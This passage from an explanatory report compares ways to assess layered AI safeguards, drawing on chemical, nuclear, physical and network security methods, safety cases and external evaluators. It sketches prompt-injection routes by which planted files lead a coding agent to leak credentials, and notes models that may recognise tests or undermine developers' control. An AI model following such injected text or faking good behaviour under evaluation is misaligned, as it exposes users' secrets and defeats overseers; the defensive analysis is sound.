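As attacks get cheaper, more people can also carry them out. In July, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025, but cautioned that this might not predict how soon they would match the closed models' latest gains. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that AI's progress changes the risks for every organisation.

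Zero Energy does not show that any one safeguard is harder to bypass than another, because the models had to get through a whole network. But it weakens one argument for putting limits in code first, which is that finding a flaw in carefully designed software takes rare skill and a lot of time. If AI reduces the effort needed to find such flaws faster than it reduces the effort needed to fool classifiers, the permission could no longer rank above the classifier for an expert with a week. The opposite could also happen, since developers can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. A company can't settle this from the 2025 figures for either safeguard, so it has to repeat the comparison with the models attackers can use now.

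### Deciding whether to make the claim

An assessor who has to approve or reject a ranking can take these steps:

1. Name the harm and the exact version and settings of both safeguards.
2. Check that each safeguard can affect this harm at all, and list the ways round it, including approvals and stolen logins.
3. List the relevant attackers and their budgets before looking at any results.
4. Collect the evidence for each attacker and mark it as measured or reasoned. Leave out measurements from other harms, or state the difference next to the figure.
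5. For each attacker, compare how the chance of a bypass rises with effort. If the curves cross within the budget or the uncertainty is larger than the difference, record no ranking.
6. Claim a general ranking for this harm only if one safeguard is at least as hard to bypass for every attacker and harder for at least one. Otherwise, name the attackers for whom the ranking holds.
7. Add a date and say what would end the claim, such as a changed setting, a published bypass or a much more capable model.

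Suppose the bank hires 40 experts in November 2026 and assigns them at random to its classifier or its permission. Twelve of the 20 who attack the classifier get another customer's details within a week, and none of the 20 who attack the permission do. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 36% to 81% and 0% to 17%, so they don't overlap. The bank can justify this statement:

> In our November 2026 test, the permission was harder to bypass than the classifier for experts who had a customer login and one week to get the system to disclose another customer's details.

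If the bank has no such test, it can still use what it knows about how the safeguards work, provided it states the limits:

> For outside customers, our permission is probably harder to bypass than our prompt rule, because the database software checks the account number whatever the model writes. We inferred this from the design and have not measured it. This comparison does not cover stolen logins or our own administrators, and we will review it whenever the permission changes.

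A third statement is common in sales material and security policies, but no evidence described here would justify it:

> Permissions are harder to bypass than classifiers.

The claim doesn't specify a harm, attacker, budget or version, and it treats two broad categories as if each were a single product. The bank's administrator could disprove it in a few minutes by widening the permission.

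## Assessing a layered design as safety and security engineers do

Once the bank knows which of two safeguards is harder to bypass, it still has to decide whether all its layers together give enough protection. Engineers make the same decision about chemical plants, nuclear reactors, guarded buildings and computer networks, and each field has its own procedures for it.

### Chemical plants: layer of protection analysis

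Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often a particular accident will happen despite the layers against it. Chemical companies developed the method in the 1990s. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) estimate in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that analysts have since performed several million LOPA studies. Bridges and Dowell were also the first LOPA textbook's principal authors.

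An analyst works through five steps:

1. Choose one cause and one consequence, such as a level controller that fails and a fuel tank that overflows.
2. Estimate how many times a year the cause occurs.
3. List the layers that could prevent the consequence, and keep only those that pass the tests for an independent protection layer.
4. Give each remaining layer a probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it fails when the plant needs it.
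5. Multiply the yearly frequency by these probabilities and compare the result with the highest frequency the company will accept.

If the result is too high, the shortfall shows how reliable a further layer would have to be. If several causes could lead to the same accident, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each one, as Chambers explains in a paper for the process industry.

AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines such a layer as one that can stop the accident without being impaired by its cause or by any other layer. It lists seven attributes, which an assessor could apply to the bank's classifier like this:

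| Attribute | What to check |
|---|---|
| Independent | Whether the classifier still works when the rule or the permission has failed |
| Functional | Whether it can stop this disclosure by this route, which it can't for e-mail |
| Integrity | Whether its miss rate is low enough for the protection claimed |
| Reliable | Whether it keeps running, even under heavy traffic |
| Validated, maintained and audited | Whether recent tests on the bank's own traffic support the figure |
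| Access security | Who can switch it off |
| Management of change | Whether somebody retests it before a new model goes live |

Dowell's shorter test, in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, is that the layer must "Detect, Decide, Deflect". The input probe in Claude Code detects planted text but only attaches a warning for the main model, so on its own it fails the "Deflect" part.

Suppose the tank's level controller fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm that prompts an operator to close the inlet fails 10% of the time, and an automatic shut-off valve fails 1% of the time. If the alarm and the valve are independent, the expected frequency of an overflow is:

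0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is once in 10,000 years. But if both layers read the same level sensor, the analyst may credit only one of them, according to The Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* (a BPCS is a plant's ordinary control system). Crediting the better one gives:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

The estimated accident frequency is now ten times higher, although the plant is unchanged. If the level controller also reads the same sensor, and a faulty reading started the accident, neither layer qualifies and the estimate is 0.1 a year.

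Crediting one layer is a cautious shortcut. Bridges and colleagues say that when layers are not independent, analysts need a different method, such as a fault tree, which maps the combinations of failures that lead to the accident. Suppose the shared sensor is faulty 0.5% of the time, and each layer's failure probability already includes this. Both layers then fail in about 0.55% of cases, nearly always because of the sensor, and the tank overflows about 0.00055 times a year.

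Bridges and colleagues find that new analysts have most trouble deciding where a layer begins and ends. A pressure relief valve typically fails on 0.1% to 2% of demands. But several companies found that workers had left a nearby isolation valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, even with a tag on it certifying that it was open. A closed isolation valve makes the relief valve useless, so a textbook committee told sites with this arrangement to assume a 10% failure probability until they could prove a lower one or had installed a more reliable way to keep the path open. AI safeguards can also be disabled. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off, so across all interactive sessions the prompts have a failure probability of at least 25%, however carefully users read them.

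An analyst may also count any one work team as a layer only once in a scenario. The developer who both approves exceptions to the sandbox and takes over from the action classifier after repeated blocks therefore counts as one layer at most.

The method can still fail if the analyst misjudges the consequence. In 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England and exploded. The fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days, and the economic cost was about £1 billion. Bridges and colleagues believe that most analysts would have predicted a serious but not catastrophic fire around the tank, and so would have thought the layers that companies now consider necessary were excessive. According to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, published by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the investigators recommended a high-integrity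 system to prevent overfilling and an agreed method for deciding how reliable it had to be.

LOPA's arithmetic works for AI accidents if a company keeps good logs. Suppose its coding agents attempt 50 destructive actions a year because they misread instructions. The action classifier would miss eight or nine of them at the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions. Anthropic's figure came from only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about four to 15 a year. If backups then fail one time in 20, and the agents can't delete them, the company should expect a permanent loss roughly every two or three years.

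Attacks are different because their yearly frequency can jump once somebody finds a bypass, and the failure probabilities depend on who is attacking. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed seven-layer design for government chatbots, calculates its joint failure probability from assumed independence and then corrects for correlation with this formula:

P(correlated) = P(independent)^(1−ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

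For two layers that each miss 10%, a ρ of 0.4 gives a combined miss rate of 2.5%. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between their misses, the correct rate is 4.6%. *CivicShield* also argues that its layers should overlap little because their designs come from fields as different as aviation safety and computational biology. That is a reason to test for low overlap, and the paper calls for empirical validation as the next step.

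### Nuclear plants: levels of defence

An assessor can use the International Atomic Energy Agency's five levels of defence, introduced in the first section, without knowing any failure probabilities. The assessor starts with a list of possible faults and hazards. For each one, they suppose that a level has failed and identify what the next level would do. This shows where levels are missing and which weaknesses they share.

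| Level | What it must achieve | Means at a reactor | Possible equivalent for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Cautious design and good construction | Narrow tasks and minimal access |
| 2 | Catch a deviation before it becomes an accident | Control and surveillance systems | Monitoring that pauses the agent |
| 3 | Keep a foreseen accident from damaging the core | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling | A sandbox that blocks the upload |
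| 4 | Limit a severe accident | Extra equipment and accident procedures | Credentials that expire soon and open little |
| 5 | Reduce harm outside the plant | Evacuation and medical care | Warning affected customers and cancelling credentials |

Engineers then search for common causes of failure by tracing what the levels share, such as power supplies, cooling water, rooms, software and maintenance staff. They also imagine a fire or flood in each part of the plant and walk through it to see which equipment would fail together. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008), a conference paper on chemical plants, describes layers that are "almost" independent because they share only utilities (compressed air, electricity or cooling water). Where engineers can't remove an overlap, they often estimate it with the beta factor.

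The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows how one event can defeat several levels. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which its owner had prepared for a tsunami of about six metres.

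The water flooded most of the diesel generators, the electrical switchgear, and many of the batteries, and it wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away. This removed the ordinary emergency cooling that level 3 relied on. The flood also weakened level 4, because operators had to manage a severe accident with little lighting, few working instruments, and valves that needed power or compressed air. The cores of all three reactors melted, and damage to roads and communications hampered the emergency response outside the plant.

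The plant did have diverse equipment, since some of its generators were air-cooled and didn't depend on the seawater pumps. Two of these survived the flood but were useless because the switchgear that distributed their power was under water. A third kept working, along with its switchgear, and supplied reactors 5 and 6, whose fuel did not melt. The outcomes differed because of where the equipment around the generators was located.

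Counting layers would have been misleading in another near-disaster. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation.

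For an AI system, the earlier table of what each layer depends on serves the same purpose. The equivalent of the tsunami may be a stolen administrator's account or a flawed document that several layers rely on. *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components* (Strigini, 2007) recommends listing the likely sources of mistakes before choosing how two reactor protection channels should differ. Different hardware protects against hardware faults but does little if both development teams have misunderstood the requirements. Similarly, if the bank gives two classifier suppliers the same definition of private data, and that definition omits transaction dates, both classifiers may let the dates through.

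Strigini also warns that nobody has good evidence for how much any such difference reduces joint failures. Nuclear engineers at least have decades of operating records and a slowly changing list of natural hazards. Someone assessing an AI system has to imagine more of the common causes, and a determined attacker will look for one the assessor missed.

### Guarded buildings: detection, delay and response

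Designers of physical protection trace a path an intruder could take and compare how long the remaining barriers would delay the intruder after the first alarm with how long guards would take to arrive. To do this, they need to know the possible paths, the delay at each barrier, the position and reliability of the sensors, and the guards' response time.

Suppose an intruder needs 30 seconds to climb a fence, 120 seconds to force a door and 300 seconds to open a safe. Guards arrive 300 seconds after an alarm. The total delay, ignoring walking time, is always 450 seconds, but whether the guards arrive in time depends on where the first alarm sounds.

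| First alarm | Delay remaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As the intruder starts on the fence | 450 seconds | Guards arrive 150 seconds early |
| As the intruder starts on the door | 420 seconds | Guards arrive 120 seconds early |
| As the intruder starts on the safe | 300 seconds | Guards arrive just as the safe opens |
| As the safe opens | None | Guards arrive 300 seconds late |

Slowing an intruder before the first alarm doesn't give the guards more time to respond. If the only sensor is on the safe, a door that is twice as strong doesn't help them. Moving the sensor to the door gives them two more minutes without strengthening any barrier. The response time also has to include checking that the alarm is real. If that check takes a minute, the guards arrive with 60 seconds to spare when the sensor is on the door, but a minute too late when it is on the safe.

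Sensors sometimes miss an intruder, so designers calculate the chance that at least one will detect the intruder early enough for guards to respond. If the fence sensor detects 50% of intruders and the door sensor independently detects 80%, the chance of a timely alarm is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 90%. A sensor on the safe doesn't raise this figure, even if it never fails, because it detects the intruder too late. Designers repeat the calculation for every plausible path and judge the site by the path with the lowest chance of a timely alarm. They assume that a clever intruder will move quietly while the guards could still arrive in time, and quickly once they can't.

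The comparison of times also works well for attacks on computer networks. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks took a median of 15.4 hours and a minimum of about five. Suppose a company needs four hours to confirm an alert and disconnect its systems. It would have to detect the fastest attack within about an hour, but would have more than 11 hours to detect the median one. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, so an assessor who used its times would allow far too long for detection.

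A coding agent can send a credential to an attacker in less than a second, faster than any security team can react. The company can add delay, for example by holding uploads to unfamiliar addresses for ten minutes while a monitor checks them. It can also move detection earlier, to the moment when the agent reads the planted text. Otherwise, it can only limit the damage by cancelling the credential before the attacker has used it much. *Defense in Depth: The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (2019) mathematically compares blocking attackers with delaying them and concludes that defenders do not always have to act as quickly as attackers. That is true of the test network, but it is true of the upload only if the company adds the delay.

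A company can measure its own response time by running drills. It is much harder to estimate the chance that a monitor of AI agents will detect a new kind of attack, because such attacks vary more than the climbers a fence sensor has to detect.

### Computer networks: attack graphs and penetration tests

An attack graph is a map of the steps that could lead an attacker to a target. Each point represents something the attacker could gain, such as control of a laptop, and each line represents a weakness they could use to get from one point to the next. To build the graph, an analyst needs a list of the systems, their connections, who can access what, and the known weaknesses.

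Mell, Shook and Harang (2016), in *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures*, use these maps to measure a network's depth and width. They colour each line by its type of weakness, because an attacker who can exploit a flaw on one machine can probably exploit the same flaw on another. Depth is the smallest number of different colours on any route to the target. Width is the smallest number of colours a defender must remove to close every route.

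The coding agent's credentials might be open to three routes:

| Route | Weaknesses the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| A planted file makes the agent run a script that reads `.env` | Misled model, gap in the deny rule, permitted code-hosting site |
| A planted file makes the agent upload a log that contains the credential | Misled model, permitted code-hosting site |
| A malicious extension reads `.env` directly | Careless installation, permitted code-hosting site |

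The depth is two, because the log route and the extension route each need only two weaknesses. The first route needs three, but an attacker has no reason to take it if the log is available. The width is one, since every route ends at the code-hosting site. Restricting uploads there to the company's own projects would close all three routes. Adding a second filter that runs the same model as the first would not increase the depth, because a trick that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

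Finding the exact depth and width is computationally hard on large networks, so Mell and colleagues use approximations. AI systems add a more basic difficulty, because an analyst can list the network connections and permissions but not every text that might mislead a model. The graph also shows which layers are on a route but not how strong they are, so a line labelled "misled model" could represent something that happens once in ten attempts or once in a million.

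The graph also contains only the steps its author knows about. Penetration testers attack the real system with the owner's permission, within an agreed scope and time, and report the routes that worked. An assessor can add these routes to the graph and use Common Criteria points to describe the effort each one took. Even if the testers find no working route, the graph may still be incomplete.

A defence that stops one version of an attack may not stop another. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) analyses tests in which MITRE Engenuity imitated known hacking groups against commercial security products. How well the products detected the same named technique varied greatly between evaluations, because attackers can carry it out in very different ways. For the same reason, listing "prompt injection" as a covered attack is weak evidence that a safeguard will stop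 a new prompt injection.

### How much security products overlap

Security researchers measured overlap between products years before anyone measured it between AI safeguards. Frei (2013), in *Correlation of Detection Failures*, used tests that the company NSS Labs ran on 37 products from 24 suppliers. The products included firewalls, intrusion prevention systems (which block suspicious network traffic) and endpoint products (which protect individual computers). The largest test used 1,711 exploits, which are code or data that take advantage of a software flaw.

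For each of 606 pairs of products, Frei compared the joint miss rate with the rate predicted by the product rule. The table gives the averages for some of the groups.

| Products paired | Exploits | Average miss rate of one product | Joint misses predicted | Joint misses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 endpoint products | 43 | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% |
| 16 intrusion prevention systems | 1,486 | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% |
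| Eight firewalls, 2012 | 1,486 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% |
| Nine firewalls, 2013 | 1,711 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% |
| Intrusion prevention with a 2012 firewall | 1,486 | 5.6% and 8.9% | 0.50% | 1.07% |

Across all the groups, the product rule was too optimistic for 91% of the pairs, by an average factor of 6.1. For one pair it was wrong by a factor of 87. Only 19 pairs blocked every exploit. In the 2013 firewall test, eight exploits got past all nine products, although none would be expected to if the products failed independently.

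Combining different types of product gave no clear advantage. An intrusion prevention system and a 2012 firewall had about 2.2 times as many joint misses as predicted, which is between the figures for pairs of the same type. Frei attributes this to most suppliers relying on the same sources of threat information. Pairing network products still cut the average miss rate from 5.8% to 0.8%, although the benefit varied widely between pairs.

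The tests used known exploits, so they don't measure performance against new ones. The attackers also did not adapt to the products, and the endpoint results come from a very small sample.

*ALDR* (Boggs and Stolfo, 2011) proposed measuring combined protection directly, as the share of attacks that at least one product detects. This equals 100% minus the joint miss rate. Recalculating it with one more product shows how much that product adds to the ones an organisation already has.

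In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo then measured this for websites that infect visitors' computers. For five and a half weeks, they opened links from a live spam feed on deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. They grouped the resulting 1,463 infections, which came from 730 e-mails, into 36 clusters of similar attacks. They linked each infection to its e-mail, web addresses, network traffic and files so that they could test more than 40 products of different types against the same attacks. A product received credit for a cluster only if it detected every attack in it.

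The best antivirus product caught 29 of the 36 clusters, the best service for identifying dangerous web addresses caught 22, and together they caught 33. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss about 2.7 clusters, which is close to the three they did miss. The network monitor Snort caught two of those three, and the spam filter SpamAssassin caught all three. On these figures SpamAssassin is the better addition, but it had an advantage because every attack in the test arrived as spam.

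Boggs and colleagues found only slightly more overlap on average than independence would produce, and some pairs did better than independent ones would. A given correlation matters much less when products are weak, which could explain the apparent conflict with Frei. The average product at first caught only 11.3 clusters and missed about 69%. A correlation of 0.19, roughly what Frei's 2013 firewall averages imply, increases the joint misses of two such products by about 9%. For two products that each miss 4%, it increases them more than fivefold.

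Boggs and colleagues underestimate how much correlation reduces combined detection. They write that two products with detection rates of 90% and 80% and a correlation of 0.2 would together detect slightly less than 98% of attacks. The exact formula gives 95.6%, so more than twice as many attacks get through as would at 98%.

Timing also made a large difference. When the researchers rescanned the same attacks over the following weeks, the average product's score rose from 11.3 clusters to 27.3. An assessor who tested the products only then would have rated them more than twice as effective as they were when the attacks arrived. The same problem arises if developers update an AI classifier and then test it on published bypasses. Boggs and colleagues did not measure false alarms.

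#### More recent measurements

In *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth*, Algaith (2019) measured misses and false alarms for antivirus products, intrusion detectors and tools that look for flaws in websites' code. Pairing intrusion detectors that worked in different ways greatly increased detection, with a smaller increase in false alarms. Algaith also compared the usual voting rules with an "optimal" rule, which decides whether to raise an alarm for each pattern of responses based on the losses from a miss and a false alarm. The optimal rule significantly reduced the total loss.

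A product's score on a testing service also may not represent the version a customer installs. For most of the nine antivirus products Algaith tested, the free version on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus engines, did better than the supplier's full product. Boggs and colleagues had tested most of their products through VirusTotal.

Two different methods can have fewer misses in common than they would if their misses were independent. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) tested two ways of finding 112 known software flaws. Fuzzers run a program on large numbers of generated inputs, and static analysers inspect its code without running it. The fuzzers as a group found 43 flaws and the static analysers found 40, but only 10 flaws were found by both. Both groups missed the same 39 flaws, compared with about 44 if their misses had been independent.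 Adding more fuzzers helped much less, because one fuzzer, AFL++, found 37 of the 43 flaws on its own.

Similarly, adding Yang's rule layer to a panel of AI judges helped more than adding another judge did. Yang also cites earlier research, which found that when two language models from different companies are both wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer.

Scanners that rarely agree do not necessarily protect well together. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on 67,453 skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 by all three. But more than half of all the skills were flagged, so many of the flags were probably false alarms. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, while SkillSpector, which looks for broader risks, flagged only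 6.8% of them. Measuring how much protection the scanners give together would require reliable labels for the skills they disagree about.

### What transfers to AI systems

Every one of these methods gives an AI assessor something to use, but most of the numbers that make them precise are missing.

| Method | What transfers | Data that AI developers mostly lack |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of protection analysis | The tests for counting a layer, and the arithmetic for well-recorded accidents | Attack frequencies and failure probabilities under attack |
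| Levels of defence | The search for missing levels and common causes | Long records of joint failures |
| Detection, delay and response | Timelines and response drills | Detection rates for new kinds of attack |
| Attack graphs | Routes through accounts, software and networks | The chance that a given attacker misleads the model |
| Overlap tests | Counts of joint misses on stated cases | Samples that represent future attacks |

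More testing would supply some of this data, but not all of it. Overlap tests provide the least information about the strongest safeguards, which Alotaibi and Ahmed describe as an unsolved problem. They predicted that Llama-2's resistance would make most pairs of safeguards impossible to compare, but only the guard model blocked too many attacks to be compared. Attacks on the other six safeguards succeeded between 5% and 50% of the time, which was enough to compare them. The measurement is therefore worth attempting even when the protected model is fairly resistant.

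Chemical companies also manage most of their risks without calculating them. Bridges and colleagues had expected analysts to use LOPA for a few per cent of accident scenarios. They argue that for about 95% of scenarios, the extra work adds nothing to an experienced team's judgement. They recommend learning from near misses, such as a layer that workers find already broken, and believe a plant should record 20 to 100 near misses for every loss. The industry records about two. AI developers can also record near misses, for example each time an agent reaches the last layer before a harm, but few teams have the decades of experience that make a chemical engineer's judgement trustworthy.

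A qualitative assessment can still establish facts that matter. For the company with the coding agent, an assessor could check these without knowing a single miss rate:

- whether any known route to the credential has only one obstacle on it
- which layers cannot affect this harm, so that nobody counts them
- which layers stop working if one account, model or login service fails
- whether an alert arrives early enough for somebody to act on it
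- whether anything limits the damage after the credential has leaked

The assessor might then write that every known route has at least two obstacles, that no single account can switch off both, and that the security team can cancel a leaked credential within 15 minutes of an alert. The company can check each part of that statement by inspection or a drill. It can't use the statement to calculate the number of leaks per year, and the first part would become false as soon as someone discovered a route with fewer than two obstacles.

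## Arguing that the layers are enough and keeping the argument current

The assessor's statement about the coding agent is useful only while someone can check each part and would notice if one stopped being true. Engineers in other dangerous industries write such statements as safety cases. A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a system is safe enough for a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Shah and colleagues quote the British defence ministry's standard, which defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

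The claim "our safeguards prevent misuse" is hard to evaluate as a whole. Critics can dispute it more easily if the developer breaks it into smaller claims, for example that it released the version it tested and that the testers were as skilled as the expected attackers.

Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse risk. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't give meaningful help even without safeguards. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could help and argues that the safeguards prevent it from doing so, which means only this kind of case depends on the layers.

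### The UK institute's five steps

In February 2025, the UK's institute proposed a procedure for judging safeguards against misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers:

1. state what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions
2. list the safeguards they plan to use
3. gather evidence that the safeguards are strong enough, with outsiders producing or reviewing some of it
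4. plan regular reassessments
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim

The second step covers three types of safeguard. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour from the model, and access safeguards keep some people out. Maintenance safeguards, such as rewards for reporting bypasses, keep the other two types effective. They are easy to leave off a list of layers because they don't block requests themselves, but a classifier that nobody updates becomes weaker as people publish ways past it. The institute leaves out protection against model theft, so a developer needs a separate argument for that.

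The steps don't determine how much effort a bypass must take for the layers to be enough. An attacker who needs 30 hours to get past a classifier may give up, or may consider that a small part of a six-month project.

### From bypass effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could estimate risk from the effort needed to bypass its safeguards. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds little to the risk of novices causing one type of large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with almost no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt to cause the harm as more than two weeks of work. The safeguards are refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting bypasses, and daily updates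 that train the models on newly found bypasses.

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get the requests answered, in any order and wording. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards. The developer can then plot a curve for each red-team member, showing how many requests they got answered for the time they spent evading the safeguards.

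The testers attack refusal training and the classifiers together, so the results include any weakness these layers share and the developer doesn't have to multiply their separate miss rates. The developer evaluates account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for bypasses. It tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds the time a second team needed to get past the identity checks. Adding the times assumes each obstacle takes separate effort, but a criminal who can buy a verified account and a working bypass from the same seller avoids most of that effort.

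The next step converts time into risk. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts a year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. Let *f*(*t*) describe how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the wrong success curve, apparently through a misprint, but its definitions make the intended one clear.)

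Safeguards affect the result only by costing the attacker time. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day to an assistant without safeguards, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time that the red team's results imply. The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

As an invented example, suppose 50 people a year make an attempt. Each needs 60 answers, at three a day, and anyone who gets them all has a 10% chance of success. The red team's results imply that evading safeguards would add 40 days.

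| Situation | Days needed | People who would persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 40% | 2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Assistant with safeguards, after someone publishes a complete bypass | 20 | 40% | 2 |

The assistant adds 0.15 expected successes a year with safeguards and 1.9 without them. If the developer has set a limit of 0.2, it can release the safeguarded assistant but has to act if somebody publishes a complete bypass.

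### Which assumptions carry the estimate

The estimate depends as much on how long people persist as on the red team's work. If the share of people who would keep trying for 60 days is 10% rather than 5%, the risk that the assistant adds rises from 0.15 to 0.4, twice the limit, even though the safeguards are no weaker. The paper's method estimates that share by surveying experts.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk:

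- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of work.
- A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, evenly spread.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards.
- Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The fixed number of attempts is the hardest assumption to defend as cautious. An assistant that makes a project look feasible could encourage people to try who otherwise never would have, and the model would not count them unless the experts raised *a* to allow for it.

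For several other steps, including whether the test requests represent real ones, the example offers only expert judgement as evidence. In another step, the developer assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, partly because language models at the time did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the main limitations of testing a finished model, so a developer who copied the example today would need newer evidence for that step.

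Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and consider it generally more helpful than no model. It seems useful for finding which inputs matter most, but a developer should not treat 0.15 as a measured risk. Clymer and colleagues also leave harms that happen quickly, such as a leaked credential, as an open problem.

### What developers publish

No developer's published results described here amount to a full safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documents should be required before any continued reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability, which makes it hard for safety cases to match the standards of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's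 *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's layers by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

The developers' results described in earlier sections cover parts of such a case:

| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Claude Code's action classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions | Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions |
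| Whole system under attack | Testers found one serious bypass of the production weapons classifiers in about 198,000 attempts | No figure described here |
| False alarms | 0.4% of real actions for the action classifier, and 0.05% of real traffic for the weapons classifiers | Seven denials in 720 reviewed actions, an upper limit because some may have been justified |
| Shared failures | 110 of 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the action classifier and a human tester | No figure described here |

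The last figure for Anthropic follows from its experiment on permission prompts. If the classifier and the testers had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, so their failures overlapped only slightly. Neither company's figures in the table cover failures with a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator's account or a faulty settings file.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain what a safety case should contain, but they don't report results for a particular product's layers. A customer can use their paper as a list of questions, not as evidence that Gemini's safeguards are strong enough.

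### Outside assessors

A developer that writes its own safety case has a stake in the conclusion, so readers need to know who else has checked it and what they were free to publish. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that outside testers had to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results.

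Developers offered independent evaluators wider access in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*; contract details quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

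| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Employee-like | No veto, but Anthropic can redact |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records | Subject to OpenAI's publication protocol |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
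| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks with selected models and tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Researchers embedded in the company | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Redaction can remove much of an argument even when the developer has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which important evidence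 is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

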